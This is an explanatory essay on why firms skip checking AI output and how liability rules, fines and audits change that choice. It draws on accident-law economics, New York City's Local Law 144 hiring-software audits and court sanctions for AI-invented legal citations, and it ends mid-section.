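# Why firms skip checking AI output, and how liability and fines change that choice

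## When checking AI output pays and when skipping it does

Firms use AI systems to write software, draft legal documents, screen job applicants and decide insurance claims. Some of the output is wrong, and a firm can either check it first or use it as it comes. Checking, or verification, means any step, by people or software, that tests whether an output is correct before the firm relies on it.

Checking AI output costs money, mostly for skilled people's time, and that time has not become cheaper nearly as fast as AI output has. Murray's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs* reports on a paper about this gap by the economists Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu. People who try to review generated code line by line cannot keep up, and the code often ships anyway. Catalini and his co-authors partly blame competition. But a firm may also skip a check because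 it has correctly worked out that checking would cost it more than the errors would.

A choice that suits the firm may not suit everyone else, because much of the loss from a wrong output can fall on people outside the firm, such as an applicant the software wrongly rejected or a patient whose insurer wrongly refused treatment. Economists call this external harm. They have studied similar choices for decades in work on crime and accidents, and most of what follows applies their tools to checking AI output.

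### Two rules for one decision

Suppose a firm cares only about its average profit and is deciding whether to check a single AI output. Seven quantities affect that decision, and the last column of the table gives made-up example values for them.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| k | Cost of checking one output | $15 |
| e | Error rate: the share of outputs that are wrong in a way that matters | 2% |
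| m | Catch rate: the share of wrong outputs that a check finds | 90% |
| p | Discovery probability: the chance that others find an error the firm let through, and that the firm has to pay | 5% |
| S | Sanction: all that the firm pays once others find an error (fines, damages, refunds, lost business) | $5,000 |
| B | Loss the firm bears even if nobody else finds the error | $0 |
| H | Whole harm from one error, whoever bears it | $2,000 |

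If the firm skips the check, the average output costs it e·(p·S + B) in errors. The product p·S is the expected penalty: the sanction multiplied by the probability of having to pay it. If the firm checks, it pays k for certain, and the errors that slip past the check still cost it e·(1 − m)·(p·S + B). Subtracting one total from the other gives the firm's rule, which is to check if

k < e·m·(p·S + B)

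Society's rule has the same form, with the whole harm in place of the firm's share of it:

k < e·m·H

Fines and damages do not count towards H because they only move money from one party to another. Both rules assume that a check never rejects a correct output and that correcting a detected error costs nothing. If either assumption is false, the extra cost belongs in k.

Suppose the firm in the table sends out 1,000 AI-written decisions a month, and 20 are wrong. Checking them all costs $15,000 and finds 18 of the errors. Without checks, outsiders would discover one error in twenty, and each discovery would cost the firm $5,000, so catching those 18 saves it $4,500 on average. The firm skips the checks because it would spend $15 per output to save $4.50. But the same 18 errors do $36,000 of harm, or $36 per output, so society would have gained $21,000 a month from the checks after subtracting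 their cost.

The sanction in this example is already two and a half times the harm, but the firm skips the check because outsiders find only one error in 20. To make the $15 check worthwhile, the sanction would have to reach k/(e·m·p), about $16,667. Alternatively, the sanction could stay at $5,000 if outsiders found one error in six. The firm would also check, with no change in the law, if its own loss from an error, B, exceeded roughly $583. A firm that uses AI to forecast its own stock therefore needs little prompting to check the forecasts, while one that uses AI to reject strangers may need a lot.

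### When skipping is right for everyone

The two rules lead to different choices only when a check costs between $4.50 and $36. Below $4.50 the firm checks without being made to, and above $36 it skips the check, which is also the better choice for society. Suppose a specialist has to check each output, at $50 each. Checking all 1,000 outputs then costs $50,000 and prevents $36,000 of harm, so society is $14,000 better off if the firm skips the checks, even though 20 people suffer errors that could have been caught. The firm may still owe those people compensation, even if it was right not to check.

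Checking also becomes less worthwhile as AI improves. If the error rate falls from 2% to 0.5%, the most a check can be worth to society drops from $36 to $9, so a $15 check that was worth making no longer is.

A firm can also check only the outputs most likely to contain errors. Suppose it can identify 100 difficult outputs among its 1,000, and these contain 15 of the 20 errors. The error rate in that group is 15%, so a $15 check saves the firm $33.75 in expected penalties, and the firm checks. Among the other 900, the error rate is about 0.6%, so a check would prevent only $10 of harm and skipping it is efficient. By sorting first, the firm does what society would want in both groups, even under the weak sanction that failed before. But the firm needs to know where the errors are, which is hard if it has never checked its outputs.

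Firms also choose how well to check. If software catches half the errors for $2 an output and saves the firm $2.50 in expected penalties, the firm buys it. Society gains more from the $15 human check ($36 − $15 = $21, against $20 − $2 = $18 for the software), but the firm has no reason to go that far. Under a weak sanction, a firm can therefore truthfully report that it checks every output while using the less effective check.

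### Work passed on to others

Unchecked work can burden the people who receive it even when it is correct, because if they don't know whether anyone has checked it, they have to either trust it or check it themselves. *AI Debt* (2026) lists judges, teachers, reviewers, managers, clients, colleagues and administrative staff as people who end up with this burden. The paper takes its name from technical debt, the programmers' term for shortcuts that someone must repair later, and argues that with AI, the person who makes the repair is often not the one who took the shortcut.

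Skipping a check can cost recipients more than it saves the firm. Suppose a firm saves $15 by not checking a report, and each of its five recipients spends $6 worth of time going over it. Together they spend $30 to save the firm $15, and they do so for every report, including the 98% that contain no error. The firm's rule leaves out this cost unless the recipients can bill the firm or take their business elsewhere. Society's rule needs an extra term for the recipients' time and a smaller H to account for the errors they catch.

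Sometimes the recipient is the right person to check AI output. A client who knows its own accounts may spot in a minute a wrong figure that would take an outsider an hour to find. Economists of accident law call the party who can prevent a loss at the lowest cost the "least-cost avoider", a term that *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005), a survey of the field, traces to the legal scholar Guido Calabresi. Effort is wasted when the person who produced the work is the least-cost avoider but five other people check it instead.

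Clients will presumably pay less for work they expect to be unreliable, but Shavell shows that this makes firms careful only if buyers can observe the risk of each firm's product. Buyers then pay more for safer products, and firms take the right amount of care without any liability. If buyers know only the average risk across firms, a careful firm cannot charge more than a careless one, so no firm takes care unless the law makes it. Professional work produced with AI looks much closer to the second case, because a checked report and an unchecked one can read exactly the same.

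### Raising the penalty when errors escape notice

If p is low, the obvious remedy is to raise S. Setting the expected penalty equal to the harm, p·S = H, gives a sanction of H/p, or $40,000 in the example: twenty times the harm, because outsiders find one error in twenty. (Where the firm already bears a loss B of its own, the figure is (H − B)/p.)

A $16,667 sanction is enough to make this firm run a $15 check, but the firm would skip a $30 check even though society would still gain from it. At $40,000, the firm checks exactly when society would gain from the check, whatever the values of k, e and m. A court that sets the sanction this way needs to know the harm and the chance of discovery, and can leave the firm to weigh those values.

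The Chicago economist Gary Becker gave modern form to the idea that wrongdoers respond to the probability of punishment multiplied by its size. In *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, Becker (1974) assumes that a person commits an offence if its expected benefit exceeds what the same time and effort would bring elsewhere. He applies this to tax evasion and white-collar crime as well as robbery. He needs no special theory of criminal character, because in his account offenders differ from other people in what they stand to gain and lose. In his model, society chooses how much to spend on catching offenders and how hard to punish them, aiming to minimise the combined loss from the offences, the policing and the punishment.

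Catching offenders takes police and court time, while a fine only transfers money. If offenders respond only to the expected fine, which is the chance of being caught multiplied by the size of the fine, the cheapest policy is to catch very few of them and impose enormous fines on those few. Becker thought this helped explain the harsh penalties and low conviction rates of eighteenth- and nineteenth-century England, but he also gave reasons not to go that far. Judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very severe. Society may also dislike a lottery in which one offender pays a huge sum and another pays nothing. And offenders may not respond to the expected penalty alone. The American crime data that Becker cites suggested that they responded more to the chance of conviction than to the length of the sentence. If managers respond the same way, a 5% chance of a $40,000 sanction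 will deter them less than a 50% chance of a $4,000 sanction, though the expected penalty is $2,000 in both cases.

Becker also argued that offenders should pay for both the harm they cause and the cost of catching them. On that view, $40,000 is somewhat too low because it leaves out the cost of finding the error.

American civil courts could do this job with punitive damages, which are damages above the harm. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that for deterrence courts should ordinarily award them if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. Shavell's survey contrasts a firm that dumps toxic waste at night with one that does its harm in plain view; only the first should pay extra. The same reasoning applies to an unnoticed AI error, even when the firm hid nothing, because the case for extra damages depends on how seldom anyone traces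 the harm back to the firm. But Sharkey (2013), in *Economic Analysis of Punitive Damages*, writes that the US Supreme Court has all but rejected economic deterrence as a basis for punitive damages and leans towards retribution instead, though states keep some freedom to set their own aims. A court seeking retribution would have little reason to punish a firm that did nothing reprehensible and merely declined to buy a $15 check.

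### Strict liability and negligence

So far the firm has paid whenever others found an error, whether or not it had checked. This is strict liability, a duty to pay for harm one causes, however careful one was. Most accident law instead follows negligence, under which a firm has to pay for harm only if it took less care than the law requires. According to Shavell, US courts keep strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives.

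The best-known test of how much care the law requires is Judge Learned Hand's, from the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's decision in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). A tug's crew had accidentally set loose a moored barge, which drifted off and sank with a cargo of flour while the owner's watchman was ashore. Hand reasoned that the owner's liability depended on whether the burden of the precaution was smaller than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss. If the burden is the cost of a check, the probability is the e·m that the check removes, and the loss is H, the Hand formula is the same as society's rule. A firm is negligent if it skips a check that costs less than e·m·H.

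In the simplest setting, where courts find every case and set the standard of care correctly, strict liability and negligence lead to the same amount of care. A strictly liable firm pays for its precautions and for all the harm that remains, so it picks the level of care that minimizes the total, which is also society's aim. A firm under negligence picks the same level because taking less care would make it liable for all the resulting harm, and taking more would add expense without reducing its liability.

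When errors often go undiscovered, negligence has a small advantage over strict liability. Under strict liability, checking saves the example firm $4.50 an output, because it must still pay for some of the errors that the check misses. Under negligence, a firm that has checked owes nothing for those errors, so checking saves it the whole $5. The smallest sanction that induces checking is therefore $15,000 under negligence, compared with $16,667 under strict liability.

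But Shavell's survey describes two larger drawbacks. The first is that a court can enforce only the care it can observe. Shavell's example is how often a driver glances at the rear-view mirror. Similarly, a court may be unable to tell how closely a reviewer read the AI's draft before approving it, since a log may record the click and its time but very little about the reading. Under strict liability the court does not need to know, because the firm pays for the errors and so has its own reason to care whether reviewers read the drafts.

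The other drawback of negligence is that firms may produce too much AI output. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) compares the incentives the two rules create, including the incentive to engage in a risky activity at all. A firm that checks every output still misses one error in ten, which causes an average of $4 of harm per output. Under negligence the firm pays for none of this harm, only $15 for the check, so it will produce an output worth $17 to it even though the cost to society is $19. Under strict liability, with penalties high enough to offset missed discoveries, the firm would have to cover the $4 as well and would not produce the output. If AI lets a firm produce a hundred times as much, the harm it doesn't pay for under negligence also grows a hundredfold.

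Courts also make mistakes about care, so a firm may take more precautions than are worthwhile in case a court underrates them. Strict liability has a different weakness, because victims who expect full compensation have no reason to be careful. The usual correction is a defence of contributory negligence, under which a recipient who failed to make an easy check of its own cannot recover damages.

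### Firms that cannot pay

A sanction deters a firm only up to the amount the firm can lose. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 in assets, who treats an accident that creates a liability of $100,000 exactly like one that creates a liability of $30,000. Lawyers call a party that cannot pay the full damages it owes judgment-proof. Large firms can be judgment-proof too, such as an electric utility with $100 million in assets and a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. Shavell argues that the utility may build the plant when it should not, and then spend too little on running it safely.

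The problem weakens the penalty multiplier in particular, because multiplied sanctions are more likely to exceed a firm's assets. Suppose the sanction in the example is set at the ideal $40,000 and the firm has $16,000. Under strict liability the check saves the firm $14.40, which is less than the check costs, so it skips. Under negligence the check saves it $16, so it checks. A firm with $10,000 skips under both rules. The example illustrates Shavell's general finding that under strict liability firms take less care as their assets shrink, while under negligence a firm keeps taking proper care until its assets are some way below the harm it could do, because taking care frees it from liability entirely.

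A real firm seldom goes bankrupt because of one bad letter. With AI, though, one mistake can repeat across thousands of outputs before anyone notices, and the claims can arrive together. A small company that runs many decisions through a single system may be able to pay for any one error but not for all of them together, which would make it judgment-proof.

Shavell finds a drawback in each possible remedy. Compulsory liability insurance works well if insurers can see how careful a firm is, but can make matters worse if they cannot. A minimum-assets requirement shuts out firms that ought to operate. For example, a chemical plant with expected losses of $100,000 might have to show $2 million in assets. Courts can make a richer party, such as a parent company, pay, provided it has some control over the risk. Criminal penalties reach people who have no money to lose, but are expensive to impose.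 Direct regulation of safety works only as well as the regulator understands the activity.

### Why the inputs are hard to observe

All of this treats e, m, p, S, B and H as known numbers. For AI output hardly any of them are.

A firm learns its error rate by checking, so firms that skip checking know the least about how often their AI output is wrong. A small trial may not help much. If 2% of outputs contain errors and checkers catch 90% of those, a check of 100 outputs will find no errors about one time in six, and a manager could reasonably conclude that the system is fine. The developer's test scores come from other tasks, and the error rate can change whenever the developer updates the model.

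The catch rate, m, is even harder to measure. An error that a reviewer misses looks the same as a correct output, so the only direct way to measure m is to plant known errors and count how many the reviewer catches. Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. If the checker is a second AI system, Catalini tells Murray, the two systems can reinforce the same errors when they share assumptions, giving a false sense of confidence. In that case, m is the share of the first system's errors that the second one finds, which could be far below the second system's score on errors in general. Human catch rates may also fall over time. Catalini worries that AI is taking over the junior work through which people learn to tell good output from bad.

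The probability that an error is discovered is nearly impossible to measure from outside, because court cases and news reports include only the errors that somebody found, and nobody has a list of the rest. The multiplier depends heavily on this probability. If the harm is $2,000, the sanction would need to be $20,000 when the probability is 10% and $100,000 when it is 2%, and a judge who has only the case at hand cannot tell which sanction is right.

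Most of the money terms are no easier to estimate, although they look more solid. Lost business is hard to attribute to a single error, whether the firm counts it in S or in B. Harm may be small for each person but spread over thousands, or it may be a job somebody never got. Shavell notes that courts sometimes exclude hard-to-estimate losses as too speculative, and suggests that a rough figure would often be better than none. Excluding these losses lowers S where external harm is hardest to see. Only k, the cost of checking, is fairly easy to estimate, since a firm can count hours and wages, so the one number a manager can put in a spreadsheet is a reason to skip checking.

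### Liability or regulation

Liability makes the firm pay after harm occurs, while a regulator can require the check beforehand. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, names four factors that determine which is better: whether the firm or the authority knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether it would be sued, and what each system costs to run.

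For AI output, some of the four factors favour liability and others favour regulation. The firm usually knows its own costs and tasks better than any agency could, which favours liability. A low chance of discovery and limited assets favour regulation. Liability costs less to run, at least where harm is rare, because courts deal only with the cases that reach them, while inspectors have to visit careful firms too.

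The clearest argument for regulation is the size of the fine it needs. In the example, 2% of outputs are wrong and outsiders find 5% of those, so under liability one skipped check in a thousand leads to a payment. An inspector can penalise a missing check whether or not the output was wrong. If inspectors look at one output in a hundred, a fine of $1,050 for each missing check they find, on top of the existing $5,000 sanction for errors, is enough to make the firm spend the $15 on checking. Most firms could pay that fine, and most courts would uphold it.

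But the regulator then has to know when a check is worth making. A general duty to check would also apply to a firm whose specialist costs $50 per output, forcing it to spend $50 to prevent $36 of harm. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1983) argues that using both regulation and liability is generally better than using either alone, because regulators lack knowledge and liability deters less when firms escape suit or cannot pay.

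A duty to check also has to specify something an inspector can see, such as an audit, a signature or a published report. A firm whose expected penalty for actual errors is $4.50 per output has a strong incentive to choose the cheapest option that will satisfy the inspector, and almost no reason to find out how many errors it catches.

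## New York City's audit law for hiring software

In November 2021, the New York City Council passed Local Law 144, which forbids employers from screening candidates with certain software unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Enforcement began in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) calls the city the first jurisdiction in the world to mandate such audits for commercial systems.

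The law fines employers for skipping the audit, not for errors, so the error rate and the catch rate don't affect the employer's decision. An employer saves money by auditing if the audit costs less than the expected penalty.

### What the auditor tests

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to software that uses AI or statistical methods to score, classify or recommend candidates, if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgment. The rules of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection define this as relying on the software's output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule a conclusion reached some other way. The employer is responsible for making sure the software has been audited, though the vendor may arrange the audit. The employer must also post a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates who live in the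 city about the software at least ten business days before using it.

The auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the software, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. The department does not approve auditors.

The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio. If the software passes or rejects candidates, the auditor divides each group's selection rate (the share of its applicants who go forward) by that of the group with the highest rate. In an example from the city's rules, 412 of 797 white applicants go forward (52%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants do (44%), which gives Black applicants an impact ratio of 0.84. If the software gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median in place of the selection rate. The auditor calculates the ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations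 of the two, but may leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. In another of the city's examples, white applicants have a ratio of 0.58 on a "culture fit" score. An employer with that result could post it and keep using the software without breaking this law. Other laws still forbid discrimination, and federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule.

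An audit can also miss bias, partly because the rules let auditors pool data from different employers and different jobs. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white candidates apply for each of two jobs. The software selects 20 Black and 60 white candidates for the first job, and 60 Black and 20 white for the second. Each job has an impact ratio of 0.33, but the pooled ratio is 1.0, which indicates no disparity. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports on a Stanford study that found tools can pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role.

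Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected the 116 audits they could find up to November 2024 for *Auditing the Audits*, and found worse problems. Some auditors had no real applicant data and generated scores with a random-number function, so their audits could not catch bias. In 83% of the audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could fall below 0.8 under the extreme assumption that all the applicants with missing data belonged to a single group. If those applicants resembled the known ones, the figure was 28%.

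### How the fines add up

The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and for any others on the same day, and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of using the software without a valid audit is a separate violation. An employer that did so every day for a year could therefore owe up to $546,500: $500 for the first day and $1,500 for each of the other 364. (Wright and colleagues give $547,500, which is $1,500 for all 365 days.)

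The total fine depends heavily on how the city counts violations. A penalty schedule the department proposed in 2022 set $375 for a first violation, and counted a violation as a second one only if the employer had already admitted, settled or been found guilty of an earlier one. On that reading, a first case covering a whole year might cost $375 a day, or $136,875. Failing to notify candidates is a separate violation, and if the city counted one for each candidate, a large employer could owe far more. Wright and colleagues found it unclear whether violations accrue per system, per applicant or per job posting.

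### Why a missing audit proves little

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell students search the websites of 391 employers, as job seekers might, for up to 30 minutes per employer. In all, they found 18 audit reports, two of them after contacting employers, and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

An employer with no posted audit is not necessarily breaking the law. It may not use such software, or may have decided that the law does not cover how it uses it. An employer that gives the software's score more weight than anything else needs an audit, but one using the same software that gives equal weight to the score and an interview does not. An outsider cannot see those weights. The employer may also be waiting for an auditor, have hidden the report deep in its website, or be breaking the law.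 Researchers therefore cannot tell how many of the employers without posted audits are violating the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance."

Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said that, to comply, it had stopped using tools covered by the law for jobs in New York City. Other employers publish audits without conceding that the law requires them to. The accounting firm PwC (2026) published an audit completed in May 2026 but reserved the right to argue that the law does not cover its tool.

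Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report. Much of that software may fall outside the law, so the gap doesn't show how many companies broke it. Missing follow-up audits are better evidence of weak compliance. The researchers could find 2024 successors for only 13 of 25 audit reports from 2023, though some of the other employers may have stopped using the software.

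### What the state's auditors found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to a law firm's summary, DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department relied on complaints, but 75% of the test complaints that the Comptroller's auditors phoned in to the city's 311 helpline never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer accused of the violation, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells the audits the law requires and so has some interest in stricter enforcement.

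There were extremely few real complaints, and the department had not looked into why. One likely reason is that rejected applicants seldom know whether the employer used software in the decision, let alone how much weight it gave the software's output.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the public posting. Some of the 17 might not survive a legal challenge, but if most would, the department caught only about 6% of the violations. These companies were also the easy ones to check, because all 32 came from lists that researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled of employers with published audits. The review did not cover employers that had posted nothing.

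The department had given its own explanation six months earlier, when Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, told the City Council that her agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. She called its approach "education-first". In reply to the Comptroller, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations and part of another, and promised to handle complaints better and review audits more closely. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, to study why there were so few complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had found.

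There is little sign that any employer has paid a fine. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published in June 2025. Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller found such actions "rare", and neither they nor DLA Piper mentions an employer that paid one.

### The price of an audit and the expected fine

Most auditors do not publish their prices. AI AuditsUSA does, and its *Transparent flat-fee pricing* lists a fee of $1,950 a year for a single tool. The company says market prices generally start at around $1,500 to $2,000, with complex work costing more. An employer may be able to avoid most of the fee. In CFO (2023), a magazine for finance executives, the head of the audit firm BABL AI advised smaller companies to have their software vendor take on the job. But the employer may have to collect data on applicants' race and sex that it has deliberately avoided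 collecting.

The table uses the $1,950 price and the maximum fines, but leaves out fines for missing notices. Each probability is illustrative and represents the chance that the city fines an employer in a given year for having no audit.

| Days the city charges for | Fine | Expected fine at 0.1% | At 1% | At 10% | Probability at which the audit pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500 | $0.50 | $5 | $50 | Never |
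| 30 | $44,000 | $44 | $440 | $4,400 | 4.4% |
| 365 | $546,500 | $547 | $5,465 | $54,650 | 0.36% |

If the city fines an employer for only one day without an audit, skipping the audit is cheaper even if the employer is certain to be caught, but if the city fines it for the whole year, the audit is cheaper even if the chance of a fine is only one in 280. The size of the fine therefore depends on the city's choice, and employers have no track record from which to predict that choice.

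The Comptroller's test calls suggest how low the probability may have been. Suppose one unaudited employer in 50 draws a telephone complaint each year, and a quarter of the calls get through. The department would then hear about one unaudited employer in 200. Even if it fined every employer it heard about for the full year, the expected fine per unaudited employer would be about $2,730. If it fined fewer than 71% of those it heard about, skipping the audit would be cheaper. If each fine covered only 30 days, the expected fine would be at most $220.

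Inspections could change this without higher fines. If the department inspected one employer in ten each year and could always establish a violation, a fine of $20,000, the maximum for 14 days of violations, would be enough to make the $1,950 audit worthwhile.

### When the audit becomes evidence

An audit may cost an employer more in legal liability than in auditor's fees. Local Law 144 leaves applicants free to sue for discrimination, and they can cite a published ratio below 0.8 as evidence. Wright and colleagues note that no federal agency had offered employers a safe harbour, which would protect them from liability over audits they publish under a local law.

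In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 to settle a federal case over software that rejected older applicants. If publishing a bad ratio added one percentage point to an employer's chance of paying that much, the expected cost would be $3,650, nearly twice the auditor's fee, and the total cost of complying would rise to $5,600. With 30-day fines, the chance of a fine would then have to reach about 13%, instead of 4.4%, before complying cost less than not complying. A larger employer could face a much larger claim.

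The employer also sees the result before deciding whether to post it. Several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit the law required and then declined to publish it. Auditors also said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. Yet only nine of the 386 ratios in the audits that Wright and colleagues examined were below 0.8. Selective posting would explain the difference, though the researchers could not prove it. Some employers do publish poor results: in the larger collection that Gerchick and colleagues assembled, 53% of audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. (One audit can contain many ratios, so the two figures are not directly comparable.)

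Apart from legal expenses, this added cost is a transfer to applicants, not a loss to society. A published ratio may also reveal discrimination that applicants could not otherwise detect. But the employer counts the damages in full, so it may refuse an audit that would benefit society.

A safe harbour would remove that deterrent, but it would also weaken the claims of people the software had harmed. DLA Piper suggests that employers consider having outside lawyers review their existing audits under legal privilege, which generally lets an employer withhold the lawyers' advice from an opponent in a lawsuit. Even without a safe harbour, an employer that does this can find and fix problems without telling applicants.

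The risk of a suit depends on more than city law. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the Trump administration is attacking the rule against disparate impact, under which a hiring practice can be unlawful because of its effects even if nobody intended to discriminate. Burrows argues that the rule still covers AI tools. Private suits continue, including one against Workday, a large vendor of personnel software, on behalf of older, minority and disabled applicants (The Spokesman-Review, *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*, 2026). The audits that New York requires would not test for bias by age or disability.

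### What the city changed in 2026

The department's new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The department also has more money, more staff and a new Research and Analytics Division, according to *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November warning to clients from the law firm WilmerHale. WilmerHale expects tougher enforcement and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. The department's web page on automated employment decision tools explains how to report an employer that has no audit, guidance that the Comptroller's auditors had found lacking.

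All this should raise the chance that an employer without an audit gets caught. The size of the increase depends on whether the department now looks for violations itself, which it had declined to do before Levine arrived. Even if it does, an inspector who finds no audit on an employer's website must still establish how much weight the employer gives the software's score. Wright and colleagues propose removing that requirement by applying the law to any tool that scores or ranks applicants, regardless of how the employer says it uses the result. Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers file their audits with the enforcing agency, so that an inspector could spot a missed renewal without searching hundreds of websites.

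## Lawyers who file AI-invented citations

A lawyer who cites a court decision says where to find it, so anyone can look it up. If an AI system invented the decision, a search usually reveals that in a minute or two. The brief goes to the opposing lawyer, who gains by discrediting it, and to the judge, who has to rule on it, so both have a reason to check the citations. By contrast, rejected job applicants in New York seldom know that software scored them, and a client may never open the footnotes of a consultant's report.

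Judges who find an invented citation often describe it and the penalty in a public decision. Outsiders can therefore count the errors that courts discover and see how the people who skipped the check were penalized, which is possible for few other uses of AI.

### *Mata v. Avianca* and the cases since

The problem became famous through an injury claim against the airline Avianca. The plaintiff's lawyers had limited access to federal cases through their research subscription, so they used ChatGPT to help oppose a motion to dismiss. *AI Hallucination Cases*, legal researcher Damien Charlotin's public database of such cases, records that their brief cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When Avianca's lawyers and the court questioned the decisions, the plaintiff's lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written.

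In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000. He also made them write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He found that they had acted in bad faith, mainly because of what they did after others raised the problem.

Charlotin counts a case only if a court found or implied that someone relied on AI-invented material, with a few exceptions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Around the end of 2025, his database held 712 decisions worldwide, about 90% of them written that year (Stanford CIS, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*). By October 2026 it held 2,203 matters, 1,264 of them from 2026 (Demir (2026), *Commit or Abstain?*), and by 23 November it held 2,334 (Robert (2026), *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). The United States has the most cases,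 partly because its court records are easier to search. A separate British tracker, which includes suspected cases, reached 100 in October (Lee (2026), *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

Most people who filed AI-invented citations had no lawyer, but Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, reports more than 800 cases worldwide involving licensed lawyers. In the US, Charlotin listed 18 decisions about lawyers in the 15 days from 9 to 23 January 2026, plus one about a prosecutor.

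### What courts make lawyers pay

Of the 50 decisions in that January list, 21 were about lawyers, counting all countries, and courts ordered payment in only two of the 21. One was in Chile. The other was *Hodges v. Meridian Waste* in Florida, where the court ordered a lawyer to pay $7,000 and to tell bar associations or law students about the experience. In an Israeli case, the lawyer's side won but the court refused to award it costs.

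Five of the others received warnings, and four had no recorded sanction. Two courts referred lawyers to the bar, which can suspend or disbar them. Another Israeli court dismissed the claim, and a federal court in Arizona struck out a brief and revoked the lawyer's permission to appear. Two lawyers still had to explain themselves to the court, so the total penalties may be higher.

When courts do order payment, the amounts vary widely. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025), a federal judge in Wyoming fined two lawyers $1,000 each for signing, without checking, a filing that a colleague had drafted with AI. In *LeTennier*, a New York appeal, the lawyer paid $5,000 for filing papers with 23 fake citations, according to NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*. A federal judge in Massachusetts barred a California lawyer from an insurance case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs (Law360's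 *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*). A Canadian lawyer had to pay the Law Society of Ontario C$31,150 in costs, which an expert called the highest such figure from any Canadian court or tribunal (Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026)). In one Oregon case, the total reached $109,700.

Ordering a lawyer to pay the other side's costs has an advantage over a fixed fine, because the payment is roughly proportional to the harm. An opponent who spent 20 hours searching for cases that don't exist recovers the cost of those hours, though the payment usually doesn't cover the court's time.

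The penalty also depends on what the lawyer does once someone spots the error. In *LeTennier*, the lawyer filed many of the fake citations after learning of the problem, then told the court that 90% of the citations were accurate. A Florida appeals court fined a lawyer and referred him to the bar over filings with at least 46 hallucinations, a case Law360 covered under the headline *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*. By contrast, the lawyer in *Gharavi v. Google*, a case in Charlotin's January list, had relied on the research service Bloomberg Law for a case that did not exist, and the judge imposed no sanction because the error was neither reckless nor in bad faith. That standard is more forgiving than negligence, since a lawyer can fail to make an easy lookup without being reckless.

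Leniency for lawyers who admit their mistakes encourages them to withdraw bad briefs at once, which saves the opponent and the court a good deal of work. But if an apology reduces a $5,000 fine to $500, a lawyer who plans to apologise if caught risks a fine of only $500 by not checking.

The timing of a confession also matters. Suppose a lawyer finds a fake citation in a brief already on file, and there is a 20% chance that someone else will find it and the court will fine the lawyer $5,000. Silence then costs $1,000 on average, so the lawyer has a financial reason to confess only if confessing costs less. Once the opponent has found the fake, an admission no longer helps expose it. Courts could reasonably reduce the fine by a large amount for an early confession and a smaller amount for a late apology, while making the lawyer pay the opponent's costs in both cases.

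### When skipping the lookup pays

If a lawyer billing $300 an hour can look up each citation in a minute, checking a brief with 30 citations costs $150. Whether that is worth paying also depends on how often the AI invents cases.

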